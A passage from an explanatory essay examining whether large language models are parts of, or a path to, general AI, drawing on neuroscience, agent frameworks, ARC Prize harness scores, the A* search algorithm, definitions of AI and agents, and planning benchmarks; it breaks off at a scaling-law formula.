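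Brain damage provides something closer to a removal test. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 on three men whose injuries had left them unable to tell reliably from a sentence who did what to whom. They could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets. Other patients with severe language loss can play chess or work out what someone else is likely to believe. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson conclude in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that people don't need language for these kinds of thinking. Language isn't enough for reasoning either, since some people speak fluently despite serious difficulties with it.

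By the three tests, the language areas are components of a person's ability to converse but not of the ability to subtract, which survives without them.

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) apply this evidence to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing how a language works, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". Working out whether the keys will still be on the table after someone clears it is functional, because it requires knowledge of the world and keeping track of the situation. They found that LLMs had become very good at formal competence but remained patchy at functional competence. The human brain uses different networks for the two, and Mahowald and colleagues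 expect successful AI to need a similar division. Engineers could build separate modules, or the modules could form inside one network during training.

Many people recognize something like this division in themselves. For example, someone agrees at once to help with a friend's exciting plan, then realizes half a minute later that it can't work. The first response seems to come from whatever keeps a conversation going, and some people suspect that an LLM is only a large version of that. This comparison is weak evidence, because we can't observe our own brain processes well enough to know that a separate "conversation" part produced the first answer.

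The more serious problem with the comparison is that LLMs learn much more than the language areas do. Their training text includes proofs, legal arguments and repair manuals, and predicting these well takes more than grammar. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the Hendrycks scheme, yet the language areas contribute little to mathematics. Leading models also reason by writing out their steps, so they use language for work that people with severe aphasia can do without language.

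Mahowald and colleagues accept that modules might form inside a single trained network. That possibility makes the anatomy weaker evidence about claim B than it first seems. The brain evidence is a good reason not to infer thought from fluent language. But it can't show how much thought a particular LLM has picked up along with the language, because the brain's language areas didn't develop the way a network trained on text does. Giving the model problems to solve is a better way to find out.

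### A proposer with external checkers

Whether an LLM is a component depends on the system around it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks LLMs can't plan reliably but are good at suggesting plans. He and his colleagues designed a system around this idea in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024).

The LLM receives a problem and proposes a plan. Software converts the plan into a form that checking programs, called critics, can read. Some critics test hard requirements, such as whether each step is possible, and others judge style. If a critic finds a fault, a controller sends the LLM a new request that includes the faults found. The process repeats until every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

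Suppose three blocks are on a table, with C on top of A, and B on its own. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

1. The LLM proposes putting A on B and then B on C. The critic rejects the first step because C is on A.
2. The LLM proposes moving C to the table, then putting A on B and B on C. The critic rejects the last step because A is now on B.
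3. The LLM proposes moving C to the table, then putting B on C and A on B. The critic accepts, and the system outputs this plan.

The critics guarantee that no faulty plan is accepted, however unreliable the LLM is, provided their rules describe the blocks correctly. But they can't supply a good plan that the LLM never proposes. If each proposal has an independent probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With fifteen attempts, a proposer that is right 10% of the time succeeds on 79% of problems, and one that is right 1% of the time succeeds on only 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the LLM receives the critics' feedback, but the proposer's accuracy clearly matters a lot.

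Kambhampati and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4. It solved 82% of ordinary block problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems when given up to fifteen rounds with a critic. It solved only about 10% of block problems when the actions had misleading names. The names make no difference to the critic, so the gap comes from the LLM.

In this design, the LLM passes the tests for a component. Its proposals explain which plans the system finds, and each exchange with the critics changes what it proposes next. Without it, the critics would have nothing to evaluate. For stacking blocks, though, an ordinary planning program could replace it without using language. An LLM is more useful for planning something like a family holiday, for which nobody has written down all the actions and rules. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a related loop to discover new programs.

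The division of labour between a model and its external critics can also change. Later in 2024, members of Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Without a critic, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The model was now doing some of the work that GPT-4 had needed a separate program to do. Critics were still useful for anyone who needed a guarantee, but they accounted for less of the system's success.

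### The cortex, a lobe, or the only part

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini liken the LLM in a language agent to a cerebral cortex, because it does most of the agent's cognitive processing. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town from 2023 whose residents run on GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a short written backstory. The program records what the resident encounters as sentences in a memory stream, and the LLM rates how important each memory is. The program then prompts the LLM to draw general conclusions from the relevant memories and to write a plan for the day, and adds both to the stream. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting people and asking what they would like to do, and then used their suggestions.

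The Stanford and Google researchers who built Smallville tried removing parts of this design. Human judges found the residents most believable with all the parts in place, less believable without reflections, even less believable without reflections or plans, and least believable without any access to their memory stream. Since the LLM was the same throughout, the other parts must have contributed. Removing the LLM as a test would be pointless, because every other part only stores, selects or passes on text that the LLM produces or reads.

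Ben Goertzel, whose book made "artificial general intelligence" a familiar term, says in *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* (2023) that neural networks like the one behind ChatGPT could form part of an AGI, "but not the main cognitive part". In OpenCog Hyperon, the system he is helping to build, LLMs are components that recognize and produce patterns. The system's centre is the Atomspace, a shared store of linked statements. Separate programs for logical inference, learning and directing attention read from and write to it.

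Suppose someone tells a simplified version of such a system that the bakery now closes at noon on Mondays. An LLM could translate the sentence into a formal statement for the knowledge store. The inference program would combine it with two earlier statements, that today is Monday and that the system's task is to buy bread this afternoon, and conclude that the plan will fail. A planning program would look for another shop, and the LLM would turn the result into an English reply. If the LLM only translated messages, while other parts of the system kept the knowledge and decided what to do, it would be close to an interface. Its role would be larger if the system also used it to predict which shops sell bread.

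In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) counts a system as LLM-centred if the LLM interacts with the user and coordinates any other programs that help it. A chatbot that calls a mathematics program is therefore LLM-centred. Hyperon is meant to fall outside the category because its LLM neither coordinates the parts nor contributes most of the intelligence. It is fairly easy to check from the code whether an LLM coordinates the parts. Judging whether it contributes most of the intelligence requires dividing the system's intelligence into shares, which is often impossible when the parts depend on one another.

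Goertzel's design has much less evidence behind it than designs centred on LLMs. He acknowledged in 2023 that research on richer architectures had produced less exciting results than neural networks, which he attributed partly to a huge difference in funding. He also predicted that enthusiasm for LLMs would look quaint by the mid or late 2020s. In late 2026 the leading general-purpose systems are still built around LLMs, so his design remains a proposal for using an LLM as a minor component.

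Demis Hassabis takes a position between Goertzel's and the view that an LLM could become the whole AGI. He co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). In January, Kantrowitz asked him whether the limits of current systems come from LLMs themselves (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). Hassabis said he was sure that the final AGI systems would need large foundation models, and the only debate in his mind was whether they are "a key component or the only component". If pushed, he would guess that one or two big innovations are still missing, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning.

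His claim is about foundation models, a wider category than chatbots. In the same interview he described Google's video generator as a step towards a model of the physical world, and said Google plans to merge video, images and language into one model. He could therefore be right even if a model trained mainly on text proved inadequate. He also runs research for a company that sells foundation models, and in the interview he mostly asserted, rather than argued, that AGI will need them.

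His record does give him some authority on combining parts. Speaking in Delhi in February, he proposed joining foundation models to the tree search that DeepMind used in its Go programs, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. Tree search looks ahead by simulating possible moves. In 2017, DeepMind published a test of AlphaGo Zero with the search removed. The program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its neural network simply picked the most promising move. The network alone was already very strong, rated only slightly below the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, and search took it far beyond any human player. Both parts clearly contributed to the result, but Go has fixed rules, which make looking ahead much easier than in ordinary life.

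### An intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares GPT to a forklift in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Windows on Theory, 2023). Olga Liashchuk, a champion strongwoman, can walk 24 metres with a 300-kilogram weight in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but he can move more than she can if he drives a forklift. If we measure strength by what gets lifted, it makes sense to treat it as a property of a system instead of a person. Barak suggests treating intelligence the same way. A GPT model would be a general problem-solver without goals of its own, which a person or another AI could use to pursue their goals.

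A forklift supplies nearly all the power needed to lift a tonne, while its driver decides which shelf the load goes on. The work stops if either is removed. Likewise, an LLM might account for most of what an AGI can work out without accounting for what the AGI tries to do.

Barak's forklift comparison is partly out of date. It relied on nearly all of the computation in training going into continuing text. Developers have since trained models heavily on finishing tasks, and an agent that works through obstacles for hours is less like a parked forklift. Barak did say that people could build agents out of GPT models, by further training or just by instructions, and his main point about measuring a system's abilities doesn't require the LLM to be passive.

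The comparison also shows that a component can be important without being permanently tied to one system. A different driver can use the same forklift tomorrow, and millions of users share the same model. The integration test is about whether the parts affect each other continuously during the work, as driver and forklift do, and doesn't require them to stay together afterwards.

### One model with two scores

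All this becomes a practical problem when someone has to put a number on an AI's ability. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same day, 62.7% with the plain interface (the Standard harness) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long histories (the Provider Adapter). The two scores also differ in how much reasoning the model was set to do, so the full results are more useful:

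| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter adds 35.9 points at the "max" setting and 80.5 at "low". Raising the setting from low to max adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the adapter, where there was hardly any room left to improve. Because the effect of each change depends on the other, we can't attribute a fixed share of the score to the model and the rest to the harness.

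TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beats Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games and keeps the model's own work. In the "none" row there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so the gain there presumably comes mostly from a better record of the game so far. The adapter was also cheaper in every row. Across the cases that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster, as expected if the model no longer had to work out the same things again.

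Changing only the model and keeping the harness fixed shows how much the model matters. On the private games in the Standard harness, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW warns that many reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but those scores differ in both model and harness.

We can make the opposite comparison for Sol on the public games. It scored 13.3% with the official harness. OpenAI raised this to 38.3% with its own settings, and estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 95.35% for the same model, with its parameters unchanged, using a harness called Schema. ARC Prize hasn't verified this result, and it is somewhat favourable because they reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score.

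OpenAI's settings keep the model from losing its work, as a notebook would. Schema also makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. This is closer to teaching someone a method for doing experiments. A high score with Schema is good evidence that Sol can carry out the method, but weaker evidence that Sol would have come up with the method by itself, which a claim about its own ability to explore depends on.

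### Testing the model or the system

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind give practical reasons for testing whole systems, and they also argue that the brain, like a machine, is made of distinct systems with different functions. Psychologists don't usually try to give one of those systems its own intelligence score, so an evaluator should test an AI together with whatever tools and modules are built into it.

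Burnell and colleagues admit that testing whole systems makes a model's intelligence seem to depend on its harness. It also makes tests harder to interpret. They note that if a system can search the internet, a question about a historical event measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but it still doesn't tell us which part of the system produced the answer.

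ARC Prize leans the other way. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the plain interface, so the AI has to be good at managing its own notes. That requirement is reasonable for a model meant to become the whole AGI, but less so for a component, which may rely on other parts for memory, just as the visual areas of the brain rely on other areas to remember a telephone number.

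What to test therefore depends on the claim. For claim A, that an LLM has some of the abilities of general intelligence, evaluators should test the model with as little help as possible. To predict what a product will do at work, they should test the product. For claim B, they need to score the whole system, then score it again with one part removed or replaced at a time. ARC Prize took a step in that direction when it decided to publish results for both harnesses. Outsiders can rarely go further with commercial systems, because the companies decide which parts anyone else can switch off.

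## Why a route-finding algorithm counts as AI, and what the comparison proves

A very narrow program can also be part of a larger intelligent system. For example, A* (pronounced "A star") is a search algorithm, which finds a route from a starting state to a goal by examining possible steps. Computer games use it to steer characters around obstacles. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968) while working in the Artificial Intelligence Group at Stanford Research Institute. Textbooks still teach it as AI, and a household robot with general intelligence might well use it to cross a room, but nobody expects it to turn into an AGI. LLMs are also AI and may also be parts of an AGI, which raises the question of whether they could turn into one.

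### How A* finds a route

For each place n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining distance from n to the goal. Their sum estimates the length of the whole route through n. The program always continues from the waiting place with the lowest sum.

Suppose a driver wants to get from S to G. The roads take 1 minute from S to A, 4 from S to B, 2 from A to B, 6 from A to G and 2 from B to G. The estimated time to G is 4 minutes from S, 3 from A, 2 from B and 0 from G itself.

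1. The program starts at S. A gets a total of 1 + 3 = 4, and B gets 4 + 2 = 6.
2. A has the lowest total, so the program continues from there. It finds that the driver can reach B in 3 minutes by way of A, so B's total falls to 3 + 2 = 5. It also finds a route to G, with a total of 7 + 0 = 7.
3. B is now lowest. Going through B gets the driver to G in 5 minutes, so G's total falls from 7 to 5.
4. G is lowest, so the program stops and returns the route S-A-B-G, which takes 5 minutes.

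The program found a way to G in step 2 but didn't accept it, because B still had a lower total. This is why A* can guarantee the cheapest route, as long as no road has a negative cost, no estimate is higher than the true remaining cost, and the program updates a place whenever it finds a cheaper way there. If the program were about to accept a route that was too expensive, some place on the cheapest route would still be waiting. Because that place's estimate isn't too high, its total could not be higher than the true cost of the cheapest route, so the program would have continued from there first.

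The true remaining times in the example are 5, 4, 2 and 0 minutes, so all four estimates are safe. If the estimate for B had been 5, B's total in step 2 would have been 8, and the program would have accepted the 7-minute route. For road distances, the straight-line distance to the destination is a safe estimate, since no road can be shorter.

An estimate of zero everywhere is also safe, but the program then searches in every direction. Three choices at each of 20 junctions give about 3.5 billion possible routes, so good estimates save a lot of work. Researchers call such an estimate a heuristic.

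### Definitions broad enough to include A*

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a chapter of their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define AI as the study of computational agents that act intelligently. They define an agent as anything that acts in an environment, such as a worm, a thermostat, an aeroplane or a country. They treat intelligence as a matter of degree. An agent is more intelligent if it acts in ways that suit its circumstances and goals, takes long-term consequences into account, learns from experience, and copes with changes in its environment and goals.

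A delivery robot that plans its routes with A* does reasonably well by this standard. It can choose a route with a short delay early on to avoid a longer one later, and it can handle a new destination. But A* doesn't learn from yesterday's trips, and it can't accept a goal such as "keep the customers happy" until someone translates it into places to reach and a quantity to minimize.

In this example the agent is the robot. *Problem Solving as Search*, from an earlier edition of the textbook, describes search as computation inside an agent, which looks for a route in its own representation of the world before it moves. The chapter says search "underlies much of artificial intelligence", because a problem usually comes with a way to recognize a solution but no method for finding one. For example, anyone can check whether a seating plan keeps two feuding guests apart, but producing the plan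 may mean trying many arrangements. A* is therefore AI in the sense that it is one of the field's techniques, though it may not be an agent by itself.

The broad definition of an agent given earlier comes from the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Franklin and Graesser quote it in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) and point out that every program is an agent if receiving input counts as perceiving an environment and producing output counts as acting on it. Russell and Norvig would probably not have minded, since they offered the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to separate agents from everything else.

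### A measure that includes narrow programs

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid drawing a line by giving every agent a score. They define intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

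Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. An agent that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.188, or nearly 200 times as much.

Legg and Hutter use IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as their example of a specialist, which would score very low because it does nothing useful outside chess. They rank it below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. A* would also score low, but not necessarily zero, because some environments in E reward finding a short route and present the map in a form A* can read. Others give rewards whatever the agent does. The measure thus puts A* on the same scale as an LLM or a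 person without implying that their scores are close. Legg and Hutter admit they don't know how high a person would score.

Nobody can calculate their exact scores, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Scores also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be among the simplest environments and Deep Blue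 would score well. Legg and Hutter therefore assume a reasonable choice of language, so their formula still depends partly on someone's judgment.

### Narrower definitions

Franklin and Graesser defined autonomous agents in order to separate them from ordinary programs. Under their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies because turning on the heating changes the temperature it measures next. A payroll program does not, because its payslips don't normally affect its later input and it stops after each run until someone calls it again.

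By this definition, A* isn't an agent when someone runs it once to find a route, but a robot that uses A* is an agent, because each move changes what its camera records next. Franklin and Graesser accept that a subroutine inside an agent doesn't have to be an agent.

Lawmakers, by contrast, need a definition to decide which products to regulate. The EU's AI Act applies to machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply this definition. They include "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that work from encoded knowledge, which suggests that A* counts. But they also list systems based on classical heuristics among those that may fall outside the definition.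 Their example is a chess program that works much like A*, looking ahead and scoring positions by a hand-written rule without learning from data.

The guidelines aren't binding and call for each system to be judged by its own features, so the status of a route planner built on A* remains unclear. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about a similar lack of clarity in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), when the Commission published an earlier version in February 2025.

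### Whether an LLM is an agent

An LLM takes in text and produces text, so it easily meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. Whether it meets Franklin and Graesser's depends on the software around it. The bare model calculates probabilities for the next token and stops, much like the payroll program. In a chat product, the model's reply affects what the user writes next, but the product usually waits for that message before doing more, whereas Franklin and Graesser expect an agent not to need anyone to feed it input.

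The ticket-buying system described earlier qualifies as an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense. Each command it issues determines the web page it receives next, and the harness keeps it running until it has the tickets. Its agenda came from the user, but Franklin and Graesser allow a software agent's goals to be designed in by someone else. The LLM's role in the ticket system is therefore similar to A*'s role in a robot. Each is part of an agent, but neither is an agent in their sense on its own.

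### Whether general intelligence needs goals of its own

People sometimes say that a machine can't be generally intelligent until it has goals of its own. This might mean only that the system works towards a goal, whoever chose it. A* meets that condition, since its input includes a goal, and it has a goal in a more literal sense than a chatbot making small talk does.

A more demanding version requires the system to set its own intermediate goals. General intelligence surely needs this, because nobody can list every step of an unfamiliar job in advance. The ticket-buying agent did it on a small scale when it looked for another concert because the first was too expensive.

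The most demanding version of the requirement is that the system must have final goals that nobody gave it. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require this, because the agent's rewards come from the environment, so the environment determines its goal. This is true even of AIXI, their theoretical agent with the highest possible score. Poole and Mackworth count flexibility to changing goals as part of intelligence, and a system that can adopt other people's goals has much of that flexibility. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test don't include having final goals of one's own either.

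There is some evidence from people too. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who, after damage deep in the brain, would do nothing for long periods unless someone prompted them. They had largely lost the drive to start anything, but they could still reason, and some did well on intelligence tests when a doctor asked them to take one. Such a patient would struggle to hold down a job, so self-starting matters under definitions of AGI that emphasize autonomous work. But even those definitions only require a system to keep working without supervision, which an employee can do on tasks her employer chose.

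It is also hard to say what would make a final goal a system's own. Franklin and Graesser count the drives that evolution gave people and animals as their own agendas, although people don't choose drives such as hunger. If an unchosen drive can be a person's own, a goal that came from training might be a machine's own too. The origin of a machine's goals is therefore a poor reason to deny that it is generally intelligent.

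### The comparison as an argument

The comparison between A* and LLMs can be set out as follows:

1. A* is AI.
2. A* could be part of an AGI.
3. Nobody takes A* for a path to AGI.
4. Therefore, being AI and being a possible part of an AGI are not enough to make something a path to AGI.

The argument holds if its premises, including those about A*, are true. It is useful against the claim that LLMs must lead to AGI because an AGI will probably contain one. But a counterexample only refutes a general rule. One smoker who lives to a hundred disproves the rule that all smokers die young, but we can't infer from his case how long another smoker will live. Similarly, the example of A* leaves open whether LLMs are a path to AGI.

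The first premise, that a route-finding algorithm is AI, is true under the textbook definitions and uncertain under the EU's. But the argument also works with other examples, such as early medical expert systems, which the European Commission's guidelines clearly treat as AI. These programs drew conclusions from rules that doctors had supplied, and few people now think that adding more rules would turn one into an AGI.

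The second premise depends on what counts as a part. Without A*, a household robot might bump into furniture or take long detours, so A* helps explain how the robot gets around, but not why it is generally intelligent. Someone who thinks LLMs would contribute to generality could therefore reply that they are parts in a stronger sense than A*. Lasting memory is a better example than A* for answering this reply. It would contribute to the generality of almost any system, yet nobody thinks a memory store would become an AGI if engineers kept making it larger and faster.

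The third premise is true today, but people used to expect much more from search. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver, a program that reduced the difference between its current state and its goal step by step. In 1976 Newell and Simon still argued that intelligent systems solve problems by heuristic search. Researchers lost confidence in search as a route to general intelligence partly because people had to prepare each problem before the program could start. Experience with search changed their minds, so the history of A* can't replace a similar examination of LLMs.

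### Who describes the problem

An LLM can often do that preparation. Suppose a woman leaves her office and needs to collect a parcel, buy bread and get home. Before A* can plan the trip, someone has to decide what counts as a state. Each state has to record where she is and which errands she has done, because being at the bakery with the parcel is different from being there without it. With four places and two errands, each done or not, the program needs 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. Once someone has also supplied the travel times and a safe estimate of the time remaining from each state, the rest is routine calculation.

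Researchers have tried giving this preparatory work to language models. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys systems in which an LLM writes the formal description and an ordinary planning program finds the plan. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models on parts of the job. Given a problem in plain English and a formal list of the possible actions, most models could write a description a planner could read. But the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, produced one equivalent to the intended problem only about 32% of the time. That model came out in 2024, so the figure probably underestimates what current models can do.

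The LLM's mistakes still matter, because A* guarantees the quickest route only for the problem as the LLM describes it. If the LLM leaves out the bakery's closing time, A* may return a route that reaches the bakery after it has closed.

An LLM is also much broader than A*. A* is very general in the sense that it can solve any problem that can be expressed as states, steps and costs, from sliding puzzles to assembling a machine, but someone has to put the problem in that form first. An LLM accepts a request in ordinary language, and it can also explain the route, translate the parcel slip or suggest what to do if the post office is shut. A* would score close to zero in nearly all of the ten domains in the Hendrycks scheme.

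Even with these differences, being a part of AGI doesn't imply being a path to it. But the poor prospects of A* are weak evidence about the prospects of LLMs, because LLMs are comparatively good at some of the work that people once had to do for a search program.

### LLMs against planning programs

LLMs used to be very bad at the kind of problem that search programs solve. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested them on puzzles such as stacking blocks and found that they couldn't reliably solve even simple ones. In a commonly used version of their benchmark, the block problems use at most five blocks and have solutions of at most 16 steps.

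Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than a thousand steps. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks of each kind. Each task lists, in a formal language, the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what it changes. For instance, a truck can drive between two cities only if a road connects them.

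The models had one attempt at each task and no tools. They received two worked examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. A separate program checked every plan. The ordinary planning programs, or planners, had up to 30 minutes per task. A plan counted as a success if it worked, even if a shorter one existed.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, but a language model can no longer use what it has learned about words such as "truck" and "drive". Out of 360 tasks, the systems solved:

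| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---:|---:|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a section of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, beat both when the tasks used normal names and came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu when the names were random. These results make the claim that language models can't plan hard to defend.

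But Gemini's narrow overall win depends on two of the eight kinds of problem, making sandwiches for children with allergies and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. Gemini solved 36 more of these tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but 25 fewer of the other six kinds. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the plan repeats similar actions. Someone who picked the best of the three planners for each kind of problem would have solved 253 tasks.

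Some of the problems can be solved by following a set procedure, without search. Gemini often solved the block problems by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This always works and never takes more than two moves per block. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner, so the player has to look further ahead. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

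Gemini may have recognized some of the disguised problems from its training. In its written reasoning, it consistently identified four of the eight kinds by their structure, including Sokoban, and never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success with random names, the renaming should have caused a much larger drop in solved tasks among the kinds it didn't recognize. Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group. This is fairly good evidence that it can plan with unfamiliar symbols, although it also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random.

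The tests don't measure A*'s main strength, which is guaranteeing an optimal solution. A language model doesn't guarantee one, and may not find a plan at all. The planners also needed far less computing power.

The progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is more relevant to the comparison with A* than who won. Nobody had to write a new planning program for each model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 for reasoning in general, and Corrêa and colleagues think this probably explains its improvement. A* already finds the cheapest route, so better estimates can make it faster but can't improve the route. Further work on A* has never given it an unrelated ability, such as summarizing a letter.

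### A network trained on the steps of A*

In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs, to imitate A*. They trained it only on puzzles written in a small artificial vocabulary, rather than starting with a chatbot, and it learned by predicting the next token.

They ran A* on each training puzzle and recorded every step. For the road network above, the record would start with S at cost 0 and estimate 4, then add A at cost 1 and estimate 3 and B at cost 4 and estimate 2. It would also show each time the program finished with a place, and end with the route S-A-B-G. After training, the neural network could take a new puzzle and produce a similar record followed by a solution.

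On 200 new Sokoban puzzles, a small network trained on solutions alone found the shortest solution 86.8% of the time. A network of the same size trained on the records as well found it 90.8% of the time. On mazes, the networks trained with records had the biggest advantage when training examples were few.

The researchers then tried to shorten the search. They had the trained network write 32 records for each training puzzle, kept the shortest if it led to a best solution and was shorter than the original, and trained the network further on the results. After three rounds, the network, now called Searchformer, found the best solution to 93.7% of the puzzles. On those puzzles, its records averaged 26.8% shorter than those of the A* program it had learned from.

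This doesn't make Searchformer a better puzzle solver than A*. With the safe estimates the researchers used, A* finds a shortest solution to every solvable puzzle, given enough time and memory, whereas Searchformer missed about one in sixteen. Fewer steps don't mean less computation either, because the network must run for every token of every step. Lehnert and colleagues say that simple conventional programs can easily solve these puzzles.

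Later experiments cast doubt on whether the network learned to search as A* does. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers on records of a solver's steps and found that they could reach correct solutions after writing invalid steps. Networks trained on records from different problems did about as well as those trained on the right ones, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of task. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes related work with A* and mazes, in which further training that rewarded correct answers improved the solutions of networks that had learned from mismatched records, while their written steps remained mostly invalid. Writing out extra tokens may therefore help a network for reasons mostly unrelated to the tokens' meaning. If so, Searchformer's shorter records are weak evidence that it found a better way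 to search.

Its solutions are still correct most of the time, however it finds them. Together with Gemini's planning results, this suggests that a network of the kind used in LLMs can do some of the work of a search program, but A* can't do the work of a language model. An AGI built around an LLM might therefore manage without a separate route-finder, though engineers would have good reason to keep one wherever they needed A*'s guarantee.

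## The argument that language models are a part but not a path

Further work on A* never gave it an unrelated ability, whereas further work on LLMs has given them several. Many researchers nevertheless expect LLMs to stop short of general intelligence. Their argument is roughly this:

1. LLMs have some of the abilities that make up general intelligence.
2. They lack others that general intelligence requires.
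3. The missing abilities will not come from developing LLMs further.
4. Therefore, LLMs have part of general intelligence but are not a path to it.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3. A ten-year-old has some of a surgeon's abilities and lacks others, yet she may be on the way to becoming a surgeon. Premises 1 and 2 were also true of GPT-4 in 2023, when it scored zero in four of the ten domains in the Hendrycks scheme. By 2025, GPT-5 scored zero in only one of them, the storage of new memories, so three of the four zeros were not permanent. A list of what models lack therefore gives premise 3 little support without a reason to expect a particular gap to remain.

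### Three ways from an LLM to AGI

The most direct way to develop LLMs further is to scale them up with more computation, data and training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the dispute over whether scaling will keep producing gains from the dispute over whether those gains would ever amount to general intelligence.

The gains have followed a fairly regular pattern. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average prediction error L falls as the amount of computation C in its training rises, roughly as

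L ∝ C^(−0.05)

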